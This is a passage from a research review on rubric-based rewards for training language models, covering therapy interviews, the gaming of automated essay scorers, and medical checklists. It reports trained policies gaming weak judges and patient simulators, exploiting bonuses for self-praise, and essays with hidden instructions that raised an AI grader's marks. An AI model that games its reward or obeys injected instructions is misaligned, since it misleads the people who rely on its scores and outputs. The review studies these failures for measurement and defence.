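To check whether interview length explained the scores, the team correlated the trained model's score gain in each case with the number of turns it had added. The correlation was 0.18 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.43) for the psychiatrists' ratings and 0.41 (0.19 to 0.60) for the judge's ratings of the same transcripts.

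The psychiatrists' result is evidence against the simplest worry, that raters add a little to the score for every extra turn, but it doesn't rule out the others. If the first 20 questions bring nearly all the benefit and the next 80 add nothing, interviews of 25 and 120 turns would show the same gain over an 8-turn interview. The correlation would then be near zero even though length had produced the whole improvement. Noisy ratings also pull a correlation towards zero, and the interval is wide enough to include a moderate correlation.

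A high correlation would not prove bias either, because interviewers learn more by asking more questions, and eight turns are too few for most psychiatric histories. It would be a sign of bias if the extra turns gave only an impression of care without uncovering facts. The judge's higher correlation suggests that length may affect its ratings more than it affects psychiatrists' ratings, much as completeness can sway the scoring of written medical answers. However, less noise in the judge's ratings could produce the same difference.

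Two experiments would be more informative. Psychiatrists could rate the trained model's interviews when each is cut off at 20 turns and the model is then asked for its diagnosis. The team could also tell the original model to keep going until it has covered a list of topics. The original model stopped after eight turns despite its detailed instructions, but one more sentence in the prompt might have helped a lot, as better instructions did in TherapyGym.

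Another problem with long interviews is that a real patient in distress might give up long before the hundredth question. The ratings may not reflect this, because the psychiatrists playing patients had agreed to take part in a study.

### An alliance questionnaire for a single conversation

The psychiatrists playing patients also filled in the Working Alliance Inventory, a 12-item questionnaire about the bond between therapist and patient and their agreement on the tasks and goals of therapy. In 50 of the 120 interviews, they marked every item as not applicable. The items are written for ongoing treatment, and an intake interview includes no therapy. One item, for example, is about whether what the patient is doing in therapy offers new ways of looking at the problem. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation because the psychiatrists filled in this questionnaire first. Only 21 pairs had usable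 scores for both models, and the averages for those pairs were almost identical, at 2.45 for the trained model and 2.48 for the original.

Schmidgall and colleagues sensibly treat this comparison as inconclusive. But the training rubric drew on the same theory of alliance and includes agreement on tasks and goals, so the judge scored qualities that many of the psychiatrists considered irrelevant to this kind of conversation. In the 127 simulated cases, the judge's score for alliance and communication rose from 0.321 to 0.827, the largest gain of any category.

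Some of that gain is real, since the psychiatrists reported more rapport and empathy. But with simulated patients, more than half of the trained model's alliance scores were 4 or higher out of 5, and its scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with those it received on the same cases with human patients. The model seems to have earned high scores by learning to please the simulator, and they are little help in predicting which human patients it would get on with.

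### What the trained model still missed

In the 127 simulated cases, the judge found that the trained model had left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of interviews, down from 96.9%. The measure is strict because a single omission counts as a failure. If omissions were independent, a model that covered each of ten topics 91% of the time would still miss at least one in about 61% of interviews. The turn penalty probably doesn't explain the omissions, because the trained model typically stopped after 16 turns, when it could have asked another dozen questions without penalty.

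The team also wrote 256 adversarial cases, in which patients hide a crisis behind a minor complaint, invent symptoms or press for unsafe drugs. Under-triage, or failing to send patients to sufficiently urgent care, fell from 30.5% to 12.9%, missed warning signs from 10.9% to 6.2%, and dangerous treatments from 6.2% to 0.8%. The trained model still under-triaged patients most often when they concealed the danger behind physical complaints. These figures also come from the judge and the simulator, so the rates with human patients could be quite different.

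A developer can filter a dangerous prescription out of a model's output, but filtering can't add a question the model never asked. Schmidgall and colleagues therefore suggest a checklist outside the model that would keep the interview open until the model had asked the mandatory safety questions. When the checklist is used as a minimum rather than a score to maximize, it gives the model no reason to ask every other question as well.

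## Essay rubrics: what decades of automated scoring show about gaming

Software has scored essays since the 1960s, so essay exams have a much longer record of gaming than therapy or medicine. Scoring programs that agreed well with human raters on ordinary essays have given high marks to repeated paragraphs and computer-generated nonsense. Testing companies responded with filters and kept human raters involved. Programs built on language models seem harder to fool with the old tricks, though the evidence is limited. The testing companies' best defences are mostly missing when an essay score is used as a reward.

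### How people score essays

The GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school, uses a holistic rubric, with a single score from 1 to 6 for the whole essay. Trait rubrics have separate scores for qualities such as organization and word choice.

Many experiments use ASAP, a collection of 12,978 school essays written for eight prompts. *Autoregressive Multi-trait Essay Scoring via Reinforcement Learning with Scoring-aware Multiple Rewards* (Do, Ryu and Lee, 2024) combined it with a later set of trait scores. Argumentative essays have scores for content, organization, word choice, sentence fluency and conventions. Essays about a set text have scores for content, language, narrativity and how well they keep to the prompt. Overall scores range from 0 to 3 for some prompts and from 0 to 60 for another.

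Raters need practice to apply a rubric consistently. They often score the same sample essays, discuss where they differ and agree on what the criteria mean, as Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) describe in *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*. Even then, raters can apply the criteria differently over time. ETS (2013), the company that runs the GRE, calls this rater drift and notes that researchers know little about what goes on in a rater's mind.

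Trained raters can still agree closely on essay scores that are only a modest guide to how students write elsewhere. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2000), in *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring*, found that two raters of GRE essays came within a point of each other 99% of the time. But their combined score correlated at 0.38 with trained raters' marks for the students' coursework, and at 0.16 with professors' grades for the same work. An automated scorer that copied the raters perfectly would predict those marks and grades no better.

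### What agreement with human raters can't show

Researchers usually measure how well a scorer matches human raters with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). This is a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements much more than small ones. Do and colleagues give the formula as

$$\text{QWK}=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}\,C_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}\,E_{ij}},\qquad W_{ij}=\frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}$$

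Here $C_{ij}$ is the number of essays the human gave score $i$ and the scorer gave score $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated, and $N$ is the number of possible scores. Suppose a human and two automated scorers mark four essays from 1 to 4.

| Essay | Length in words | Human | Scorer X | Scorer Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 200 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
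| C | 300 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 400 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Both scorers get only essay D wrong. X misses by one point, so its average squared error is 0.25. Y misses by two points, so its average squared error is 1. To find the chance level, pair each of the four human scores with each of the scorer's four scores. The average squared difference across the 16 pairs is 2 for both scorers. X therefore has a QWK of $1-0.25/2=0.875$, and Y has $1-1/2=0.5$. (The $(N-1)^2$ cancels out.)

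A third scorer that gives one point per hundred words would have a perfect QWK of 1. But if essay A contained four copies of its text, its score would rise from 1 to 4. Ordinary essays can't expose this weakness, because students who write well under time pressure also tend to write more. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts*, looked at GRE essays that ETS's software had flagged as too long. Among those of 800 to 1,000 words, 35% on one task and 74% on the other had the top score.

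*Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) gives another example of the same problem. A scorer trained on 26,095 real answers achieved an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1 on new ones. (F1 combines the share of correct answers a scorer recognizes with how often it is right when it accepts one.) The researchers then tested it on artificial answers built with three gaming strategies, and it accepted 6%, 19% and 44% as correct, depending on the strategy.

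### Writers who set out to trick e-rater

ETS studied this weakness in its own scorer, e-rater, before using it on the GRE. For *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited people with expertise in writing and language to trick it. The 27 who took part included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own assessment specialists. They received a description of how e-rater worked, including some of the cue words it looked for. For each of two prompts, the team asked them to write one essay that e-rater would score too high and another that it would score too low. Two trained readers also scored the essays without knowing what each writer had intended.

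Of the 30 essays meant to score too high, 26 did, and 20 of those scored at least a point above the readers' average. Lowering the score unfairly was harder, and only 10 of 24 attempts worked. The most successful trick was to repeat paragraphs several times, sometimes with a reworded first sentence and a few changed words. Other writers rambled or used faulty logic while keeping the vocabulary relevant and the sentences complex.

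Across all 63 essays, Powers and colleagues found that e-rater came within a point of the human readers about 65% of the time, compared with 93% on the ordinary essays in their earlier study. The human readers still came within a point of each other 92% of the time. The writers had more information than most students would, but the comparison shows that a scorer's agreement with human readers on ordinary essays is weak evidence of its resistance to deliberate attacks.

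ETS added filters for repetition and irrelevant answers, and began using e-rater on the GRE in 2008. Ramineni and colleagues describe a scoring method that uses e-rater only as a check. If e-rater and a human rater differ by no more than half a point, the human score stands. Otherwise, a second person reads the essay, and the final score is the average of the two human scores. A student who fools e-rater but not the human rater gains nothing, because the disagreement only brings in another human rater.

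### BABEL and the reply from ETS

In 2014, Les Perelman of MIT and three undergraduates built BABEL, a program that turns up to three keywords into pages of grammatical nonsense. It took them four weekly meetings, Perelman (2020) recounts in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*. They designed it around published descriptions of e-rater, which measured vocabulary sophistication by word length and rarity.

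Perelman submitted 38 BABEL essays to ETS's practice website for the GRE. All scored between 4 and 6, and 16 got a 6. One of the top-scoring essays contained the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Length seems to have helped, because 14 of the 16 had between 950 and 999 words. Perelman made essays that long by mixing paragraphs from two BABEL essays on the same keywords.

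ETS responded by running a much larger test and building a detector. For *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) generated 106,239 BABEL essays for 100 prompts from five exam tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and flagged none. A 2016 version scored many of them lower, but the researchers wrote that the scores were still much higher than the essays deserved.

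They then trained a classifier to tell BABEL essays from real ones, and it made no mistakes on 41,260 test essays. It flagged 90 of 434,656 essays from real exams, according to the paper's table. (The abstract gives 76, but that covers only one of the five tasks.) Human raters had given all but one of the flagged essays the lowest score or judged them impossible to score. In a high-stakes exam, a flag sends the essay to a human.

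Perelman replied that the detector solves a problem that doesn't exist, since no student can run BABEL during an exam, and that the real concern is students who learn to pad their essays and insert long, rare words. Cahill and colleagues agree that students are unlikely to write like BABEL, but they cite a 2014 ETS study suggesting that small amounts of its vocabulary have little effect on scores. When researchers replaced up to 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer synonyms, between 80% and 90% of essays kept the same score. Perelman objects that this is only about ten words in a 200-word essay.

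Perelman is right that detecting one program's output doesn't enable a scorer to assess an essay's meaning. But the practice website lacked the human rater used as a safeguard in the real exam, so the BABEL scores show a weakness in e-rater, not in the whole exam.

### Memorized essays in real exams

Students can memorize filler that fits almost any essay topic. In *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013) studied this filler, which they call shell language, in over 200,000 GRE essays. They checked their detection software against the judgement of two scoring experts, then used it to choose essays for rescoring. They found no evidence that shell language had affected the original scores, although those scores were lenient overall. This is reassuring about the exam, but it doesn't show how e-rater would have scored the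 essays without human raters.

E-rater seems to have been more vulnerable on its own. Ramineni and colleagues found that its scores for test takers in China were as much as 0.60 standard deviations above human scores on one of the GRE tasks. Perelman quotes other ETS researchers who suggested coaching schools as one possible explanation. Students could memorize large chunks of polished text, which e-rater would reward but a human might recognize as slightly off topic.

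Pearson has seen the same tactic in its English test, where test takers memorize whole essays with gaps for the topic. In *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025) reproduce one that begins, "One of the most conspicuous trends of today's world is a colossal upsurge". They trained a detector on 213 answers and tested it on 106. It caught 32 of the 55 answers that relied heavily on templates and flagged none of the other 51. They accepted a lower detection rate to avoid penalizing honest test takers.

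After Pearson released the first detector, its detection rate fell steadily as test takers switched templates. Each update raised the rate, which then fell again. Meanwhile, online coaches started warning that a template alone would not earn a high score, and test takers also had to address the question and write correct English. Detection did not end the gaming, but it seems to have made honest preparation more worthwhile.

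### Language models as essay scorers

Language models can in principle consider what an essay means, which e-rater's measures of vocabulary and grammar could not. But with only a prompt, they don't match human marks very well. *Beyond Score Prediction* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several on ASAP. With a simple prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged a QWK of 0.43 and Qwen3.7-Max averaged 0.45. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 0.56 on one of the five test splits. A single human rater gets about 0.805, and ETS's guidelines for e-rater recommended at least 0.7.

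Some of the disagreement arose because DeepSeek and Qwen both scored essays too low. When the team asked Qwen to explain why each essay did not deserve the next lower score, its QWK rose to 0.51.

Old tricks may work less well on scorers that use language models. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested a system in which language models detect relevant features in an answer and a regression formula turns them into a score from 1 to 5. They took 545 short answers that students had written about how to handle situations such as a conflict between two project leaders, altered them in several ways, and scored them again.

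| Change to the answer | Average words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 |
| Paste in a second copy of the answer | 107 | 2.82 |
| Name the skill being tested | 62 | 3.09 |
| Restate the scenario | 96 | 3.12 |
| Add a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | 66 | 3.28 |

Repeating the answer lowered the score, whereas an earlier study of an older kind of scorer found that repetition added 0.93 points on a six-point scale. Extra length by itself did not help. Random typing errors had little effect until they reached about 35% of characters, and Walsh and Ivan report that the system was also generally robust to changes in writing sophistication. The stock sentence raised scores a little and made them less spread out, which suggests that weak answers gained the most.

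The results are encouraging, but Walsh and Ivan work for the company that built the system, and they designed it to ignore writing quality. A typical essay rubric includes word choice and sentence fluency, so its scorer has the harder task of rewarding good style without letting it hide an empty argument.

Unlike e-rater, a language model grading an essay can also follow instructions that the writer has hidden in it. In a small experiment in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), such instructions raised GPT-4.1's marks by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale when the grading prompt had no protection against them.

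### A rubric rewritten for the model

Human raters adjust to a rubric by discussing examples, so a model given only the rubric's text may need different wording. Harada and colleagues let models rewrite the rubric. In each round, a model scored ten essays, compared its scores and reasoning with the human scores, and proposed a new version. The team kept the new version only if it improved agreement with human scores on a separate set of 100 essays.

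After ten rounds, QWK had risen by up to 0.47 on an ASAP prompt and up to 0.19 on TOEFL11, a collection of essays by learners of English. Four of the five models improved on ASAP, but only two did on TOEFL11.

In one comparison on ASAP, the official rubric produced a QWK of 0.26, and a version refined from it produced 0.46. Refining a single sentence that asked for a rating of the content from 1 to 6 produced 0.48. The detailed official wording gave the model no advantage once it could learn from human scores.

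The rewritten rubrics included explicit rules that assign a particular score to essays with a certain feature. Such rules can make scoring more consistent, but they may also be easier for a policy to satisfy without writing well. Harada and colleagues selected the rubrics only for agreement on ordinary essays, so their method would keep a rule that rewards length if the better essays in the sample were longer. A rewritten rubric is also a new instrument, so evidence that the official rubric is valid doesn't automatically apply to it.

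### Rewarding the scorer, the feedback or the writer

Developers can use essay scores to train models that mark essays, comment on them or write them. Each use creates different opportunities for gaming.

Jin and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, to mark ASAP essays. For each essay, the policy wrote feedback and then gave a score. The reward depended on the distance between its score $\hat{s}$ and the human mark $s$:

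$$r_{\text{score}}=-\frac{|s-\hat{s}|}{0.1\,M}$$

Here $M$ is the range of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 6, $M$ is 5, so an error of one point lowers the reward by 2. The trained model reached an average QWK of 0.802, compared with 0.784 for supervised training.

People had assigned the marks before training began, so the policy had no judge to fool. It could still learn shortcuts such as scoring by length, because it gets the same reward as it would for understanding the essay whenever both methods lead to the same mark. A high QWK does not rule out such shortcuts, because the test used ordinary essays on the same eight prompts as the training data.

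The policy's feedback got worse as its scoring improved. Jin and colleagues measured feedback with 166 yes-or-no items on coverage, evidence, faithfulness to the essay and safety. They then trained another version of the model with an added reward for its score on these items. The table shows the results on one test split, with GPT-5.5 judging the feedback.

| Model | Agreement with human marks (QWK) | Feedback score |
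|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Small model before training | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Trained on marks only | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Trained on marks and feedback | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The decline to 0.56 looks more like neglect than gaming, because nothing in the reward depended on the quality of the feedback. On one prompt, feedback improved early in training and then deteriorated. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model at first used its comments to work out the score, then learned to score without them. A version trained to give only a score had almost the same QWK, which fits this explanation.

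Rewarding the feedback prevented the decline without reducing scoring accuracy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge during training, so the gain does not come only from fitting the judge that supplied the reward. But training and testing used the same 166 items, so the result could still reflect a gap in the rubric.

The scores of real teachers' comments suggest what that gap might be. The team selected 50 good examples of teacher feedback from the ASAP materials, and these scored only 0.69 overall and 0.46 for coverage. The untrained model scored about the same overall, though on different essays. Jin and colleagues consider the comments incomplete because they often omit suggestions for revision. But a good teacher may deliberately comment on only two or three problems that the student can fix. If so, the rubric rewards completeness at the expense of judgement, as clinical checklists can.

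A senior evaluator also compared 43 pairs of model-written comments, and the rubric matched the evaluator's choice in 40. This supports the rubric, but the comments in each pair differed in length by no more than 10%, so the test provides little evidence about whether the rubric favours long, exhaustive feedback. The evaluator did not rate the trained model's comments.

None of these studies trained a model to write essays with essay scores as the reward. BABEL is the closest experiment with an established essay rubric, but its developers did the optimizing themselves. *AdvancedIF* trained a policy against rubrics, but those rubrics measured instruction following, not essay quality. That policy learned to assure the judge that it had followed every instruction. These results make it plausible that a policy trained on essay scores would learn phrases that the scorer overvalues, but they don't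 show whether its essays would also get better.

### How a student differs from a policy

A student might take an exam a few times, but a policy gets many more attempts. Jin and colleagues sampled eight outputs per essay and made 25 passes through the training data, or 200 scored attempts per essay. A model trained to write with the same settings would get 200 attempts at each prompt.

Students also have to guess what earned their marks, often with help from coaches and online forums. GRPO updates a policy directly from how each essay scores relative to others in its group, so even a weak trick could spread. Suppose a stock sentence adds 0.17 points to an essay's score, as it did on average for the short answers in Walsh and Ivan's test. If the scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.5, the sentence raises an essay's advantage by about 0.34.

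A language model trained with an essay rubric as its reward may keep using the template even in a letter or report that nobody is scoring, whereas a student can forget it once the exam is over.

The testing companies' defences depend partly on human limits. ETS could reasonably say that no student would produce BABEL's prose from memory, but a language model could do so easily. The GRE also used a human rater, so e-rater alone didn't determine the final score, while in a typical training loop the judge's score goes straight into the reward.

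Developers do have one advantage over exam companies, which is that they can inspect all of the policy's work. Samant and colleagues found that raters often gave a template the benefit of the doubt until they had seen nearly the same wording several times. A judge that reads one essay at a time would miss this repetition, but a developer can search for it across thousands of essays and return to an earlier version of the model if the model has come to rely on a trick.

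## Medical answer checklists: an experiment that measured gaming

The essay studies trained models to mark essays. For medical questions, developers have trained models to write the answers themselves, using a checklist score as the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of the gain in score came from gaming. A weak judge gave a growing share of the new credit for criteria the answers did not meet. Using a stronger judge mostly fixed this problem. But when three frontier models compared whole answers without the checklist, they usually preferred the untrained model's answers.

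### A new checklist for every question

A competence rubric applies the same items to every performance, but these checklists have a new set of criteria for each question, and the judge answers yes or no to each criterion. Doctors wrote the criteria for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese test, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Some criteria carry negative points because they describe things an answer should not do. The score is the sum of the points for all criteria met, including the negative ones, divided by the positive points available.

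GPT-4.1 is the standard HealthBench grader, and it is far from perfect. Physicians graded thousands of answers on 34 criteria that recur across conversations. When *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with a sample of those grades, its macro-F1 was 0.71. (Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met".)

Hiring doctors to write checklists is expensive, so models write most of the ones used in training. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, each question with a sample answer and had them draft criteria. They merged the drafts, then had a model analyze two excellent answers and add criteria for what made them exceptional. The resulting dataset covers about 110,000 questions, 27% of them medical. The medical questions have more than 30 criteria each on average.

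Neither kind of checklist has a record of use on practitioners. Researchers could follow doctors for years after the Canadian clinical examination and count complaints, but no comparable evidence exists for these checklists. The criteria also differ from the examination's because many of them state a fact the answer should contain, such as how blood plasma changes in pregnancy. This makes the checklist more like an answer key than a description of skill.

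Results from these checklists therefore don't transfer automatically to a therapy scale. They are still informative because the reward has the same form (a list of items, a judge and a weighted sum) and often the same bias towards thoroughness as an OSCE checklist. Researchers have also checked each criterion for gaming, which they have not done for therapy.

### The gains on HealthBench

Gunjal and colleagues reported a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench, but a smaller experiment of theirs is more informative. They trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others, which let them compare physicians' criteria with model-written ones.

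| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Model-written checklist, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written checklist, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written checklist | 34.8% |

A checklist or a reference answer alone adds about 8 points to the plain rating, and the two together add 12. Physicians' criteria did no better than model-written ones based on a good answer. In the main experiments, a fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than question-specific checklists. This is slightly discouraging for competence rubrics, which are also fixed, although their items are far more detailed.

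A system called ORBIT produced a much larger gain. In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, Wang, Linus and colleagues (2025) started with 2,082 medical consultations. For each one, their program retrieved similar HealthBench cases and their criteria, and a model wrote a new checklist in the same style. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with GRPO and tested it on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult cases excluded from the retrieval. They later repeated the training with up to 28,000 consultations.

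| HealthBench-Hard | Untrained | 2,000 consultations | 28,000 consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total** | **7.0** | **27.5** | **37.3** |
| Completeness | 0.8 | 38.1 | 48.9 |
| Context awareness | 0.0 | 16.8 | 31.3 |
| Accuracy | 24.1 | 31.8 | 38.1 |
| Instruction following | 45.0 | 43.7 | 49.1 |
| Communication quality | 57.5 | 45.3 | 42.1 |

One model scored answers during training and another, GPT-4.1, graded the test, so the policy did not just learn what one judge rewards. Accuracy rose by 14 points, and the score on emergency referrals rose from 9.3 to 51.6. But completeness rose far more than accuracy, by 48 points, and communication quality got worse.

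Answer length is an obvious possible cause of inflated scores. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies a correction that takes 7.84 points off a HealthBench-Hard score for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000, and adds points for shorter answers. After the correction, KMed-31B scores 25.25 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol scores 41.21. KMed's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6-sol's about 1,700, so KMed, the smaller model, must have led by roughly 42 to 39 before the correction.

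This makes some headline results hard to interpret. Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on RubricHub, and it scored 69.3 on HealthBench, above the 67.2 that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5. The model may have scored well because it learned a great deal of medicine or because it learned to cover everything a checklist might include.

### Two judges and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues set out to separate these possibilities. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions from RubricHub, and separately on 19,806 science questions. For each subject, they ran the training twice, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B.

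Their reward formula also gives an answer credit for avoiding features with negative weights:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{k:\,w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $g_k$ is 1 if the judge decides that criterion $k$ holds and 0 if not. In the earlier question about warfarin and ibuprofen, the three criteria had weights of 5, 3 and 2. The answer that told the user to skip a warfarin dose scored 1.0, and the safe answer that left out the signs of bleeding scored 0.8. If we add a criterion with weight −10, "suggests changing the warfarin dose without asking a doctor", the dangerous answer gets $(10+0)/20=0.5$ and the safe one gets $(8+10)/20=0.9$.

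In the actual training data, however, every weight was positive, so the part of the formula that could have penalized a bad answer had no effect. Li and colleagues had tried including penalties, but the trained model's HealthBench score fell from 66.2 to 63.2, which they attributed to judges being inaccurate on negative criteria.

To check which credit was deserved, Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three frontier models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel was not used in training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and the strong judge on 92.1%.

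The two judges look much more alike when they are compared with human experts. On a separate set of about 3,200 expert decisions on medical answers, the weak judge had a macro-F1 of 76.3, the strong judge 80.2 and the panel members between 79.7 and 80.9. A developer who saw only those figures might well choose GPT-4o-mini, which is much cheaper.

### What share of the new credit was wrong?

The main measurement is the exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, the team had the policy answer 300 test questions, and looked only at criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

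$$\text{Exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_c w_c\,n_c\,r_c}{\sum_c w_c\,n_c}$$

The sums cover every criterion $c$ of every question, and $w_c is the criterion's weight. The indicator $n_c$ is 1 if the credit is new at this check and 0 otherwise, and $r_c$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects the credit and 0 otherwise. Here is an invented example with five criteria.

| Weight | Training judge, last check | Training judge, now | Panel members who accept | Result |
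|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | Yes | 3 of 3 | New, correct |
| 4 | No | Yes | 0 of 3 | New, wrong |
| 2 | No | Yes | 1 of 3 | New, not counted as wrong |
| 1 | No | Yes | 3 of 3 | New, correct |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | 0 of 3 | Not new, so ignored |

The new credit has a total weight of 12. Under the unanimity rule, 4 of that is wrong, a rate of 33%. A majority vote would give 50%, so the unanimity rule makes the published rates conservative.

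| Training run | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, strong judge | Between 15% and 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, weak judge | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong judge | Between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept climbing while the panel's score for the same answers levelled off. Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed nearly the same rise in medicine. They got better scores from the panel but exploited the judge's errors just as readily.

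The 65% is a share of new credit only, and it can rise simply because the policy has fewer real improvements left to make. Some of the new credit also comes from borderline criteria that are credited at some checks and not at others. Training with the weak judge still improved the medical policy's score from the panel, which credited a criterion only if all three members accepted it. That score rose from 0.246 to a peak of 0.379 and ended near 0.360.

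Results on HealthBench were similar. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. By these figures it lost about a fifth of its gain, though the paper reports a quarter. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. Most of the harm from using the weak judge was therefore that the second half of training brought no further improvement.

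A second study shows more directly that judge error can cause this pattern. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added a known fault to the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench questions with an ordinary judge's score, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer had an irrelevant feature, such as certain words, a blessing or self-praise. They recorded the score and the bonus separately, so they could see the policy switch from increasing the judge's score to increasing the bonus.

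With no bonus, training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, training lowered it to 36.1. Bonuses for particular words or for blessings mostly cancelled the benefit of training, leaving scores of 44.4 and 43.2. The policy never learned to exploit a fourth bonus, for an unusual format. It tended to exploit a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. Real judges are unlikely to have a fault as large and consistent as a 0.5 bonus, so these runs show how gaming develops but don't measure how severe it usually is.

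### Credit for things the answer doesn't contain

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria across their four runs and had language models sort them by type of mistake. Three types were about equally common. The example criteria below are invented.

| Type of mistake | Share | The criterion | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for part of a criterion | 36.0% | Tells the user to call an ambulance and not to drive | "Call an ambulance." |
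| Credit for something only implied | 34.6% | States that a six-week-old with a fever needs to see a doctor today | "Fevers in young babies deserve close attention." |
| Credit for something merely similar | 29.4% | Recommends a ferritin test to check iron stores | "A blood count can help to explain tiredness." |

A policy can cause these mistakes without any clever trick. If it writes a little about every relevant topic, it will partly meet many criteria, and a lenient judge will credit many of them. The weak judge made about seven times as many such mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the mistakes come from the task of checking criteria, not from a blind spot in one model. The stable mix also suggests that the policy produced more of what had worked from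 the start rather than inventing new forms of deception.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Using three frontier models to check every criterion is an expensive way to detect when training has stopped helping. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge.

They put the checklist into the policy's instructions and have it write an answer. Then they calculate how probable each word of that answer is to the same policy in two situations, with the checklist in view and without it. If the policy has learned to write such answers unprompted, the two figures will be close. The gap is the average difference:

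$$\Delta^{(t)}=\text{average of}\;\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o)-\ell^{\text{cond}}(o)\right]$$

Here $o$ is an answer written with the checklist in view, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability of its words, computed first without the checklist and then with it. Suppose a typical word has a probability of 0.45 without the checklist and 0.60 with it. The gap is then $\ln 0.45-\ln 0.60=-0.29$. If training raises the probability without the checklist to 0.55, the gap shrinks to −0.09.

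Within each run, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge in medicine, both peaked at step 250, while the training reward was still rising at the end. A developer could therefore stop training when the gap stops shrinking. The benefit was small, though. Across the three policy sizes, stopping by the training reward lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points on the panel's 100-point score, while stopping by the gap lost at most 0.13.

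The signal works because the panel scores answers much higher when they are written with the checklist in view. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 this way, twice the best score that training with the weak judge achieved without the checklist. The checklist helps this much because it is full of specific facts that make up much of the answer.

Because the signal's target is an answer written to satisfy the checklist, it cannot detect that the checklist itself is a poor guide. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end, so under this rule the developer should continue training, even though judges without the checklist came to prefer the untrained model in that run.

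### Better with the checklist, worse without it

For that run, the three-model panel compared the trained and untrained models' answers to 500 questions. It preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of them with the checklist, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% without it. The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality, rated without the checklist | Untrained | Trained | Change |
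|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

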